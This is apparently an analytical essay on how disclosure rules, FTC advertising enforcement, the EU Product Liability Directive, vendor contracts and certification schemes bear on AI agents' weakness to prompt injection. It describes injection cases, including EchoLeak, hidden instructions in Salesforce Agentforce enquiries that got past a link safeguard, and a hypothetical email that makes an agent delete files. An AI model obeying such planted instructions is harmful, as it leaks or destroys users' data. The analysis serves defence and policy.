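Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, studied how long software companies took to fix flaws. They combined records from CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, with data from SecurityFocus, a website where researchers published flaws. They estimated that public disclosure of a flaw made a fix nearly two and a half times as likely at any given moment. For example, if a company's daily chance of releasing a fix rose from 1% to 2.5%, customers' average wait would fall from 100 days to 40.

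This is a large effect, though researchers didn't choose at random which flaws to publish. If they tended to publish the ones that were easy to fix, the estimate would be too high. Still, the estimate suggests that Aim's silence may have delayed EchoLeak's fix. But publishing in January would have shown attackers how to steal data from most Copilot customers, who couldn't have fixed the flaw themselves.

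Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, examined breach notification laws like the Californian one that Grigg praised. American states adopted these laws at different times, so they could use complaints to the Federal Trade Commission to compare changes in identity theft across states from 2002 to 2009. The laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by an average of 6.1%. Breaches caused at most about 35% of identity thefts with a known cause, so the reduction in all identity theft was probably closer to 2%.

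The second effect is much less certain than the first. An earlier version of the study, using data up to 2006, found no statistically significant effect. Complaints are also an imperfect measure of theft, since a notice may prompt people to check their accounts and report thefts they would otherwise have missed. That would make the laws look less effective than they are.

### Flaws that sellers can't fully fix

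Arora and colleagues measured how quickly companies released patches, and a patch usually removes the flaw. Gruss doesn't think Microsoft's fix removed the flaw from agents in general. Like David C, he blames the mixing of instructions and data, and he thinks a lasting solution needs either strict external controls or a new design. Aim benefits from this diagnosis because it sells protection for AI agents, but the National Cyber Security Centre, which published David C's post, doesn't sell security products.

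A later case supports Gruss. In June 2025 he named Salesforce's Agentforce, which handles customer records, among the products that might have similar flaws. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes one that the security company Zenity reported to Salesforce a year later. A stranger could submit a sales enquiry containing hidden instructions, and the agent would leak customer data when processing it. Salesforce already had a safeguard against leaks through outbound links, but the attack got around it. The company repaired the safeguard on 18 August 2026, and Zenity published its findings on 24 September.

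The repair closed the route by which the data left, but the agent still reads enquiries from strangers. Zenity warned that any agent that combines untrusted input, rich output and access to sensitive data is open to similar attacks. Salesforce took about two months, compared with Microsoft's five. Sellers might be learning to handle these reports, but two cases can't establish a trend.

Arora's result therefore probably applies to the parts of an agent that work like ordinary software, such as a safeguard that checks outgoing links. Publicity can push a seller to fix those parts faster. There is less reason to expect publicity to speed up a fix for prompt injection itself, because no one in the industry has one. Until one exists, a detailed disclosure may help attackers more than customers, unless it also tells customers how to protect themselves, for example by cutting off the agent's access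 to confidential files.

Breach notification is useful even without a patch. A company that learns its agent has leaked a contract can change passwords, warn the other party and restrict what the agent can read. The evidence from identity theft is therefore more relevant to agents than the small effect it shows might suggest, since business customers can often do more with a warning than a person whose identity number has been stolen. But somebody has to detect the leak first, and with a hosted agent, much of the evidence may be in logs that only the seller can read.

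## Government orders against unsupported claims about AI products

In the United States, consumer protection law limits what a seller can claim about its product's security, even if the seller says nothing about the product's flaws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices, and state attorneys general enforce similar state laws. Since 2024 they have used these laws against the makers of a weapon scanner, a detector of AI-written text and a tool that summarizes medical records. All three companies had advertised a level of performance that their customers could not easily check.

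### The evidence a seller needs

The FTC (1984) requires advertisers to have a "reasonable basis" for any objective claim before they publish it. How much evidence is reasonable depends on factors including the consequences if the claim is false, the cost of getting evidence and the amount that experts in the field would want. If an advertisement says it has a particular kind of support, as in "tests prove", the seller needs at least that support. A seller without evidence breaks the law even if its claim later turns out to be true, although the FTC often won't pursue such cases.

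This rule partly answers Grigg's objection that security sellers may not know how good their products are, because ignorance is no defence to a charge of making an unsupported claim. A company that doesn't know how often attackers will hijack its agent may still sell it, but may not advertise a hijacking rate.

True statements can also break the law. Under the policy the FTC (1983) set out for Congress, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choice. The agency judges an advertisement by its overall impression. Accurate small print may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. If a claim has two reasonable interpretations and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one.

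Vague praise that ordinary customers don't take seriously is exempt, so a company could probably call its product "the smartest agent on Earth". But the FTC refused to treat "electronic miracle" as harmless exaggeration when a company used it to sell a television antenna, because the phrase made the company's other inflated claims more believable.

The FTC is also reluctant to bring cases about cheap, frequently bought products that customers can easily evaluate, since a seller who lies about them will lose repeat business. AI agents are the opposite, at least on security, which customers cannot easily evaluate.

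### Evolv's weapon scanners

Evolv makes walk-through scanners that use AI to look for weapons. When the FTC announced its case in November 2024, the scanners were in more than 800 American schools. The agency alleged that Evolv had falsely advertised that they would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. In October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. Evolv had in effect advertised that its scanners avoided the trade-off between missed threats and false alarms, which also applies to prompt injection filters.

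A second charge concerned a test by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, which Evolv had promoted as the work of "a trusted, fully independent third party". *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) summarizes the allegation that Evolv helped design the test, worked with the centre to remove negative information from the report, sponsored lunches at the centre's conferences, and disclosed none of this. NBC Chicago reports that Evolv released a 25-page version of the report and withheld a 52-page one, which showed that the scanner had detected only 58% of knives. Somebody later released the longer version by mistake in response to a records request.

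The FTC objected to how Evolv described its part in a test of its own product, not to its taking part. Companies that commission an evaluation usually have some say in it, and they can avoid this charge by describing their role honestly.

Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing, and a federal judge signed the order on 5 December (FTC, *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*, 2024). Evolv may not make any claim about weapon detection, false alarms or test results unless it has competent and reliable evidence. But it doesn't have to publish a detection rate or say how it measures one. Some schools got the right to cancel their contracts. Evolv (2024) noted that it had to pay nothing and that the FTC had not challenged the "fundamental effectiveness" of its technology.

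Schools got no refunds because the Supreme Court had ruled in 2021 that the FTC can't recover money for past deception through the type of lawsuit it used here. Ferguson thought that even letting schools out of future payments was barely within the agency's authority. Another commissioner, Melissa Holyoak, thought it exceeded that authority (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, 2024).

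### Workado's 98.3% accuracy

Workado sold subscriptions to a detector of AI-written text, which it advertised as 98.3% accurate. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado had neither built the underlying model nor tested it on the kind of text its customers submitted, which was mostly marketing copy and other everyday writing. Students in Norway had trained the model for an undergraduate thesis, using abstracts of academic papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado took its figure from their published results for academic text. On a mixture of non-academic text written by people and AI, the students' best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model recognized only 53.2% of the AI-written text.

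Workado's figure came from a real test of the wrong material. A company would be in a similar position if it tested an injection filter on short chat messages and then advertised the result to customers who wanted to protect an email agent. Liu's results for PIGuard suggest that the error in that company's figure could be larger than Workado's.

In its April 2025 press release, the FTC mistakenly gave 53% as the detector's accuracy on general text. That figure was only the share of AI-written text that the detector caught. If the 74.5% and 53.2% come from the same test, with equal amounts of AI-written and human-written text, the model must have recognized about 96% of the human-written text. Workado's claim was still far too high, but a regulator that confuses two measures in a simple case may also struggle to interpret attack success rates.

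The FTC's *Decision and Order* against Workado, dated 21 August 2025, lasts for 20 years. Workado must have evidence for a claim about accuracy when it first makes the claim and each time it repeats it. Such a rule would be demanding for sellers of agents, who often replace the model or its safeguards within weeks of a test. Workado must also keep records of why its test data suit the expected use, of how it kept them separate from the training data, and of any evidence that contradicts its claims.

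A buyer would want to see these records, but Workado has to show them only to the FTC. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) had described a duty to post a statement of the evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order omits this duty, though one of its definitions still refers to it. EPIC (2025), a research centre that campaigns on privacy, had asked the FTC to require independent testing, arguing that the average consumer has no way to test claims about AI. Another group had asked that Workado publish the detector's efficacy on its website. The FTC declined both requests, saying its ban on unsupported claims already dealt with the problem. Workado had to email its subscribers about the settlement.

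### Pieces Technologies' error rate

Texas went further than the FTC in making a company explain its figures. Pieces Technologies, based in Dallas, sells software that summarizes patients' records and drafts clinical notes. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. A hallucination is a false or misleading statement in the output. To support that rate with 95% confidence, a company would need to check about 300,000 outputs and find no severe errors. The rate also means little unless a hospital knows which errors count as severe and whether Pieces counted summaries, sentences or individual facts.

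Texas found the claim "likely inaccurate" and alleged that it may have broken the state's deceptive trade practices law, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. The attorney general announced a settlement with Pieces in September 2024. Pieces must now disclose in its marketing any known risk of error, what its metrics mean and how it calculates them, according to State AG Report. Kelley Drye adds that Pieces can have an outside auditor substantiate its figures instead of explaining the metrics.

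Similar terms would help buyers of AI agents by requiring sellers to state what counted as a successful attack, who wrote the attacks, how many attempts each scenario allowed and whether safeguards were on.

Pieces denied any wrongdoing and defended its rate. It told the HIPAA Journal that the agreement has an unusual five-year expiration and that the attorney general can cancel it after one year. Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024). Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* reports that Pieces said it paid no penalties.

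### Two claims about prompt injection

Suppose two companies sell email agents. One advertises that its agent "stops prompt injection". The other advertises that "no attack succeeded in 720 attempts", and it did run that test.

"Stops prompt injection" is an objective claim about what the product does, so the seller needs evidence before publishing it. No test could provide enough evidence, because the claim covers attacks that nobody has written yet. The FTC would consider how much evidence experts consider sufficient, and it could cite David C's warning about this claim. A single successful injection would also show that the claim, read literally, is false. The FTC could therefore argue both that the claim is false and that it lacks support, as it did against Evolv, which advertised that its scanners would detect all weapons.

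The seller's best defence might be that its customers are experts, because the FTC judges a claim aimed at a well-educated group by what that group knows. Heads of security may know that no product stops every injection, but they could still take the claim to mean that this one stops nearly all of them, and the seller would need evidence for that too.

The claim about 720 attempts is much harder to challenge, because it is true and the seller has the test records to support it. The FTC would have to show, perhaps with a survey, that reasonable buyers take the claim to mean more, for example that the agent will withstand the attacks they are likely to face. It would then have to show that the test doesn't support that broader meaning. If the seller had run the same scenarios repeatedly with a fixed set of attacks, as Trajectory Labs did, the agency could cite that as evidence.

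The result would depend heavily on how the seller presented the figure. The figure would probably be deceptive under a heading such as "Immune to attack". A seller that described the scenarios and warned that some risk remained, as Anthropic did when it announced auto mode, would have a good defence. The defence would be weaker if the seller had left out other tests it had run in which attacks succeeded.

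The law therefore encourages sellers to replace promises with test results. This helps buyers, who can at least ask how the seller ran a test. But a seller can comply by choosing an easy test and reporting the result accurately.

### Enforcement in 2026

The FTC still brings cases over claims about AI, and some settlements require sellers to pay. In August, the FTC (2026) finalized orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 over an AI-powered marketing service called "Active Listening", which the agency alleged they had falsely described.

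In July the agency also proposed a policy statement under which AI companies risk deceiving consumers if they alter their models' outputs to comply with state laws, as Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports. Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns*, objects that the proposal doesn't identify any false advertisement or deceived consumer. The proposal doesn't address how well models resist attackers.

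Texas has become more aggressive towards technology companies. Law360's *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (2026) describes how the state can seek penalties for harm to Texas as a whole, without tying them to the number of customers affected. The state often files in rural counties, and it sued the games company Roblox in a county of about 265 people. A seller facing such penalties would have far more to lose than Pieces did.

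None of these actions concerns prompt injection. To bring such a case, a regulator would have to establish how much evidence a claim of robustness requires. In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), the law firm Crowell & Moring considers the standards for AI performance claims still in development, but expects them to require information about how the seller trained and tested the model. The research on adaptive attacks would help a regulator argue that a fixed test set isn't enough.

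### Statements to investors

Companies that sell shares to the American public must describe the main risks to their business, and investors can sue over important misstatements and omissions. A developer therefore has a reason to be more candid with investors than with customers. Warning investors that attackers might hijack its agents gives it some protection against lawsuits, while the same warning in an advertisement could reduce sales.

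A developer can truthfully report a good test result to customers and warn investors that later attacks may succeed, so a difference between the two statements isn't proof of deception. A general warning also doesn't help a buyer choose between products, because it gives no attack success rate. But if a company told customers that its agent stops prompt injection and told investors that it might not, the warning would be good evidence that the company knew its advertising was exaggerated.

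### Late cases and large buyers

These cases come long after the sale. Workado advertised its accuracy figures from at least November 2022 until June 2024, and the final order came 14 months after it stopped. The FTC acted against Evolv about two years after the withheld test report became public. An agent developer might replace its model several times over a similar period, so few customers would still be using the product by the time an order arrived.

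Cases are also rare compared with the number of companies that advertise AI products. The FTC began its campaign against deceptive AI claims in autumn 2024 with five actions. It said in its 1984 policy that it would rarely disclose investigations of advertisers' evidence before completing them. Buyers therefore can't tell whether the FTC has found a claim sound or has never examined it.

Large businesses get less help than small ones. Only the FTC can enforce the federal law, so customers can't sue under it. Texas lets customers sue under its own law, unless they are businesses with assets of $25 million or more. The right to cancel in the Evolv order excludes schools that bought 15 or more scanners or had first tried the product for at least 30 days, presumably because the FTC thought these schools had been able to judge the scanners for themselves. This makes some sense for scanners, since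 a school would soon notice a high false alarm rate. A company that tried an email agent for a month would learn much less about the agent's security, because it might not receive any hostile emails.

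## The European Union's product liability law and the contracts agents are sold under

If an agent obeys an injected instruction and destroys a customer's files, the customer would first look to the contract for compensation. A seller could back its security claims by promising compensation in the contract, which economists would call a signal. But the contracts of two leading sellers leave nearly all of the loss with the customer. A new EU directive overrides such terms for consumers, but it does not protect most business buyers.

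### What the sellers promise

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which apply to businesses, offer its services "as is", with no warranty that they work well. The customer is responsible for all activity under its account and for deciding when a person should review what the model produces. Anthropic excludes compensation for lost data, lost profits and other indirect losses, and limits any other compensation to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The limit applies even if Anthropic was negligent, as far as the law allows. Anthropic promises to defend customers only against outsiders' claims about intellectual property.

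OpenAI's services agreement for businesses had the same 12-month limit in its May 2025 version. ConductAtlas, an automated tracker of companies' terms, reports that the version dated 1 January 2026 keeps it. OpenAI is more generous in that it warrants that its services will match their documentation in all material respects, and its limit doesn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Under that warranty, a customer could have a claim if OpenAI promised resistance to prompt injection in the documentation, which gives OpenAI a reason to leave such promises out.

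OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make customers responsible for what agents do on their behalf, including purchases, and require customers to supervise agents in a way that suits the task and its possible consequences. If an agent buys the wrong thing, the customer must raise it with the bank or payment provider. The clause on agents makes no exception for actions that an attacker caused.

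Individuals get similar terms. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the user responsible for all "Actions", meaning whatever Claude does on the user's behalf, and disclaim any warranty of security. The limits on damages are:

| Contract | Most that the seller agrees to pay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, business | Fees from the previous 12 months |
| Anthropic, business previews | $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less |
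| Anthropic, consumer | $100 or six months' fees, whichever is more |
| OpenAI, business | Payments from the previous 12 months |
| OpenAI, business betas | Nothing |

The second row comes from Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*. Auto mode was a research preview from March to July 2026, so a company that relied on it then could probably have recovered no more than $1,000, whatever the damage.

These limits create moral hazard. Suppose a company pays $2,400 a year for an agent and would lose $500,000 if someone hijacked it. Security work that cut the risk from one hijacking in ten years to one in a hundred would save the company an average of $45,000 a year. With its liability capped at a year's fees, the seller would save at most $216 a year per customer. The seller might still do the work to protect its reputation.

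Sellers have a reasonable defence of these limits. A company that charges a few thousand dollars a year can't promise to cover losses of unknown size, especially when one injection might work against thousands of customers in the same week. Such limits are also common in software contracts. But because both sellers use much the same limit, a buyer can't tell from the terms which agent is harder to hijack.

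The contract can also make it harder for customers to find out for themselves how well an agent resists prompt injection. OpenAI's agreement forbids them to bypass "protective measures or safety mitigations". Read literally, this could rule out the injection tests that VentureBeat advised buyers to run, although OpenAI may permit some tests under other policies. A customer that breaks the rule loses the contract's protection against claims for indirect losses. OpenAI offers customers an independent auditor's report on its security controls once a year, but they must keep it confidential.

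### Software as a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a law from 1985. It makes manufacturers compensate people for harm from defective products even if the manufacturer took reasonable care. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. With a few exceptions, states can't offer more or less protection than the Directive does. Consumers will sue under the national laws, so in a state that misses the deadline they may have to rely on older rules.

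The Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. So it covers agents that run only on a website, which the Cyber Resilience Act probably doesn't cover. A company that builds an agent around another developer's model counts as the agent's manufacturer, and the model's developer counts as the manufacturer of a component. If a defect in the model made the agent defective, the consumer can recover the whole loss from either of them. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the consumer can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative.

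The old rules continue to apply to agents that were on the market before the deadline. An update can bring such an agent under the new law only if it is a "substantial modification". Unless product safety rules set another threshold, an update qualifies if it changes the product in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment didn't foresee and also changes or increases the danger. A new model that made an agent easier to hijack might qualify, but a routine security fix probably wouldn't.

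### Proving a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety the law requires or people have a right to expect. Courts may consider cybersecurity weaknesses and the way the seller presented the product. A seller that advertised an agent as immune to attack would raise the standard the agent had to meet. Warnings do less to lower that standard, because listing a defective product's dangers doesn't make it safe. If a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, courts also consider whether it failed to do so, which could matter for a prompt injection filter.

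Courts will have to decide whether weakness to prompt injection counts as a defect. The standard is what the public at large is entitled to expect. Sellers can argue that nobody is entitled to expect an agent that resists every attack, because no agent does. But few people who set up an email assistant expect that a stranger's message could make it delete their photographs. A claimant would probably have a better case if the agent could delete files without asking, or if the seller had not fixed a known weakness.

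Under the Directive, a seller can't reduce the compensation by blaming the attacker. If it controls the product's updates, it also can't avoid liability by showing that a weakness in the software arose after the sale. It may be able to pay less if the claimant was at fault, for example by not installing an update. The user's approval of the deletion may be a weak defence, because professional testers in Anthropic's own study approved 86% of dangerous commands, and the Directive treats foreseeable lapses of concentration as part of a product's normal use when courts judge its safety.

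A manufacturer can also escape liability if the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. The manufacturer's own knowledge doesn't matter, so Grigg's uninformed seller could not use its ignorance as a defence. The general weakness to prompt injection is already public, so the defence would work at best for a truly new kind of attack. Member states may keep existing laws that remove this defence, or remove it for particular kinds of product.

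The European Union cites the "asymmetry of information" between manufacturers and claimants as a reason for making evidence easier to get. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and to compile new documents from its records. For an agent, the evidence could include activity logs, prompt injection test results and warnings from researchers. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned.

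If the technology is so complex that the claimant still faces excessive difficulty proving a defect or its link to the damage, a court will presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The manufacturer may try to rebut any of these presumptions.

These rules could force a seller to disclose test results that it chose to leave out of its system card, but only to the person who sues. Courts can keep trade secrets confidential, so other buyers may see only the judgment. Member states must publish final judgments from their higher courts, and the European Commission will collect them in a public database. Buyers may learn something from these judgments, but probably years after the product has changed.

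Sellers can't use a contract to exclude or limit their liability under the Directive, so the liability limit in Anthropic's consumer terms would have no effect on a claim under it.

### Which losses count

Only individuals can claim, not companies. They can recover for death or injury, including medically recognized psychological harm, and for damage to property unless they use it only for work. They can also recover for destroyed or corrupted data, unless they use the data even partly for work. A self-employed designer could therefore claim for a damaged laptop that the family also used, but not for the client files on it.

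Many injection attacks would cause none of these kinds of damage, because the attacker wants to steal something. The Directive leaves data leaks to data protection law and doesn't cover purely financial losses. Victims of the data leaks and financial fraud that Trajectory Labs tested for would probably have no claim under the Directive unless the attack also caused damage that it covers. EchoLeak would also fall outside the Directive, because it exposed data without destroying it.

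Deletion is the clearest case that the Directive covers. Suppose a consumer in Portugal pays $20 a month for an agent, on terms like Anthropic's. A stranger's email contains a hidden instruction to empty a folder, and the agent follows it. The folder held family photographs, which cost $1,500 to recover, and the accounts of the consumer's translation business, which cost $500 to recover. The same email reaches a design company that pays $30,000 a year for the agent. The company loses project files worth $200,000, and one of its employees loses private photographs kept on a work laptop.

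| Lost files | From the seller under the Directive | From the seller under the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer's photographs | $1,500, if the agent was defective | At most $120 for all the consumer's losses |
| Consumer's business accounts | Nothing | Included in the same $120 |
| Company's project files | Nothing | At most $30,000, and probably nothing |
| Employee's photographs | The cost of recovering them, if the agent was defective | Nothing, as the employee has no contract with the seller |

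The consumer might also get something for distress if Portuguese law allows it, but would get nothing for photographs that a backup could restore for free. If the company had bought on Anthropic's business terms, those terms would exclude liability for lost data and give no warranty about quality. On OpenAI's terms, it might recover up to $30,000 in direct losses by showing that the service didn't match its documentation. To recover more, it would generally have to prove gross negligence or wilful misconduct. If the company's clients sued over the missing work, it would probably have to bear those claims as well.

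In principle all of them could sue the attacker, but they would have to find the attacker first. A seller that has compensated the consumer may be able to recover the money from the model's developer if the model was the defective part.

### The evidence from cash machines

Supporters of liability argue that sellers will take more care if they have to pay for failures. The best-known evidence in computer security is Anderson's comparison of cash-machine fraud in four countries. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. According to Anderson, banks in those countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud, while American banks had much less fraud.

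This is suggestive, but weak evidence of cause and effect. Anderson gives no fraud figures in the paper and relies on his own survey from 1994. Machine design or other differences between the four countries' banks may also have affected fraud. The rule could also hide fraud in Britain's records, since a bank that wins nearly every dispute can record a theft as the customer's mistake. The true difference could therefore be larger than the recorded one. A stronger study would follow the same countries before and after a change in the rule, as Romanosky and colleagues did with breach notification laws in American states.

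The comparison has become a standard teaching example, but no data have been added to it. Moore (2023), in *Security Economics Knowledge Guide*, gives no figures when he says that liability gave American banks an incentive, which British banks lacked, to invest in anti-fraud technology. Anderson, however, says that the American banks spent less in total but spent it more effectively. If he is right, liability mattered mainly because it changed what the banks bought. He also says that the epidemics of fraud ended the European banks' complacency, which suggests that large enough losses can make a company careful under either liability rule.

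Consumers who use an agent with its default settings are in much the same position as the bank customers, who could do almost nothing to make a cash machine safer. The comparison fits companies less well, because a company and its supplier can both protect an agent, while Anderson expects trouble when the party able to protect a system isn't the one that suffers from its failure.

### Seller or deployer

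The seller can retrain the model, strengthen its safeguards and study attacks across all its customers. One improvement can protect every customer, whereas customers working alone would each have to discover the same attack. The seller also holds the test results, so it is better placed than its customers to judge how risky the agent is.

The deployer, the company that puts the agent to work, decides what the agent can reach. Mick McNeil runs Deliverance AI, which sells banks software for controlling their agents. Constantin (2026), in *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*, quotes him as saying that "no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection". His company's product gives an agent only the tools and data that an administrator has approved, and can require a named person to sign off on important steps. A model's developer may not know whether a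 customer has connected its agent to sensitive systems such as payroll. If the developer covered every loss, customers would have less reason to restrict their agents' access, and careful customers would pay higher prices to cover the losses of careless ones.

McNeil's view also suits his business, since banks that bear the losses have more reason to buy his controls. When Constantin asked what had triggered a human approval or a stop in real use, McNeil replied that the company doesn't discuss individual customers' operations. Buyers of these controls therefore have the same difficulty checking a vendor's claims as buyers of agents do.

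The Directive takes account of the deployer's choices in one situation. The manufacturer of a defective component isn't liable if the defect is due to the design of the finished product or to instructions from that product's manufacturer. A model developer could use this defence if another company built the model into an agent that deleted files without asking for confirmation.

There is a strong case for making the seller pay for consumers' losses, because the seller chooses the default settings and few users could improve on them. When the customer is a company, sharing the loss seems better. If the seller in the earlier example accepted a limit of ten times the annual fee, the security work would save the seller up to $2,160 per customer a year instead of $216. The customer would still bear at least $476,000 of a $500,000 loss, which would give it a strong reason to restrict what the agent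 could do. Insurance could cover part of the customer's share.

In the United States, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The draft had one Republican backer in early December 2026, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If "third parties" excludes a developer's own customers, the draft would help someone whose records leaked from a company's hijacked agent, but not the company itself. If it covers financial losses and leaks, it could still help people whom the EU Directive leaves out.

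Liability could also make sellers less candid. Anthropic published browser attack rates of around 30% for two of its models, and claimants could use such figures as evidence. Under the Directive, a court could also order a seller to hand over unpublished tests, so a cautious seller might choose not to run them. The Directive reduces this incentive in some ways. A seller can't defend itself by saying it didn't know of a weakness that others could have discovered, and releasing an update doesn't by itself prove that the earlier version was defective. But a court can't penalize a seller for withholding the results of tests it never ran. A legal duty to test, with minimum standards for the tests, would address this problem more directly than liability does.

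## Certification paid for by the seller: Common Criteria, web trust seals and pollution audits

If the law required companies to test their agents, buyers would have more reason to trust tests run by an outside examiner than by the seller. But in most certification schemes the seller chooses and pays the examiner, and an examiner who fails too many products may run out of customers. AIUC-1, an insurance-linked certificate for AI agents, is recent. Schemes that certify security products, websites and factories have longer records, and researchers ran a randomised experiment on how to choose and pay the examiners of factories.

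### How a Common Criteria evaluation works

In the 1970s the American government realised that commercial computer systems were too insecure for its secrets. It later issued a standard called the Orange Book, under which engineers at a division of the National Security Agency evaluated products. Anderson considers it a strength of this system that the government carried out the evaluations it relied on. But Anderson and Fuloria report in *Certification and Evaluation* that an evaluation often took two or three years, so certified products lagged well behind the rest of the market.

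European governments let commercial laboratories do the less demanding evaluations, at the vendor's expense, and the Common Criteria kept this arrangement. A protection profile sets out the threats that a type of product, such as a smart card, should withstand. The vendor of a particular product writes a "security target", which states what the product protects, against which threats and in what configuration. The laboratory checks the product against these documents and reports to a government body, which decides whether to issue a certificate.

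A certificate therefore means that the product meets its target, and the target may leave out things that customers care about. Microsoft obtained an evaluation of Windows NT that applied only to computers without disks, which few customers used. An IBM device for protecting banks' encryption keys earned the highest rating under a similar American scheme, but the rating covered the hardware and not the software that controlled how banks used the keys. Researchers including Anderson found a serious flaw in that software. According to Anderson and Fuloria, most of IBM's customers hadn't known that the certificate didn't cover the software. A certificate for an AI agent could have the same gap if it covered the model but not the agent's tools and permissions.

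An evaluation can still be good for sales. Oracle had several products evaluated and advertised them as "unbreakable". Researchers soon found vulnerabilities, but Oracle's senior staff maintained that the campaign had been a great commercial success.

### Why laboratories compete to be lenient

A vendor that needs a certificate will look for the laboratory that asks the fewest questions, charges the least or finishes soonest. Anderson and Fuloria compare this to English school-leaving exams, which competing companies sell to schools. Schools choose the exams they think are easiest, and by 2007 even the head of one exam company admitted that declining standards were a problem.

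The governments behind the Common Criteria foresaw this and required laboratories to hold a licence, which they could lose for poor work. But in *How Certification Systems Fail*, Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012) knew of no case of a laboratory losing its licence. They add that laboratories with high standards complain of losing business as a result.

A government can have reasons not to discipline a laboratory. In the late 1990s, Britain and Germany objected that French proposals for digital tachographs, which record lorry drivers' time at the wheel, were insecure. The French wrote a protection profile that suited their own industry and had an English laboratory evaluate it. Britain then accepted the French design rather than challenge the evaluation and damage confidence in the laboratories it licensed.

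These examples come from critics of the system, and mostly from disputes. Anderson wrote in 2001 that the Common Criteria had not proved satisfactory in any of the half-dozen or so disputed cases he had worked on, but sound evaluations are less likely to end in disputes. The critics explain convincingly why laboratories would be lenient, but they give no figure for how often a laboratory passes a product that a stricter one would fail.

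### The payment terminals

The clearest failure concerns the terminals where shoppers enter their card PINs. A criminal who tampers with one can collect card details and PINs from everyone who uses it. The British banking industry's protection profile required that tampering with a single terminal cost at least $25,000. Cambridge researchers, including Murdoch and Anderson, examined the two most common models and found them trivial to tamper with. Criminals were carrying out similar attacks on one evaluated model before the researchers published.

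The researchers asked who had evaluated that model and requested the report. The evaluator's name and the report should both be public for a Common Criteria evaluation, but the researchers couldn't find out the name and were refused the report. A licensed laboratory had evaluated the terminal, but no government body had ever certified it. APACS, the banks' trade association, ran the scheme and kept the results confidential. It called the terminals "Common Criteria evaluated", a phrase that few people would distinguish from "certified". GCHQ, the British agency responsible for the Common Criteria, said it was not responsible because nobody had applied to it for a certificate. Because nobody outside the scheme could name the laboratory, the threat of losing its licence could do little to discipline it.

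This mattered most to bank customers, who had no part in choosing the terminals. When they disputed transactions, banks cited certification as evidence that their systems were secure but frequently withheld the reports, so the customers' experts couldn't look for gaps in the evaluation. Anderson had warned in 2001 that certification could leave users worse off, because a court might be less willing to order the release of technical documents about a certified product.

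Murdoch and colleagues suggest that manufacturers perhaps shouldn't be free to choose the laboratory and the type of certificate when other people must rely on the result. Anderson and Fuloria recommend that the owners of power stations and factories lead the certification of their control systems, because these owners bear the loss if an attack succeeds, know their equipment well and buy enough of it to make demands. Shell, for example, agreed to push for one private company's certificate in its purchasing requirements. Anderson and Fuloria think regulating the certifiers is very likely to be a bad idea. Their solution might work for a large bank that buys AI agents, but a small firm lacks the expertise and the buying power.

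### TRUSTe's seal

Websites can also buy a trust seal. In the 2000s the best-known seal came from TRUSTe, which certified sites' privacy practices and charged up to $7,999 a year. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, checked whether sites with the seal were safer than sites without it.

Edelman needed a measure of trustworthiness that ordinary visitors didn't have, so he used results from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. Its software entered a different email address in each web form it found, then counted the messages that arrived. It also used a separate virtual computer to install each program a site offered and scan for spyware. Other tests looked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to bad sites. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

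He compared about half a million of the most visited sites. The table also includes BBBOnLine, a rival seal from the Better Business Bureau, an American network that handles complaints about businesses.

| Sites | Untrustworthy | Total | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 50 | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 13,148 | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine privacy seal | 3 | 287 | 1.0% |
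| Without BBBOnLine privacy seal | 13,196 | 529,094 | 2.5% |

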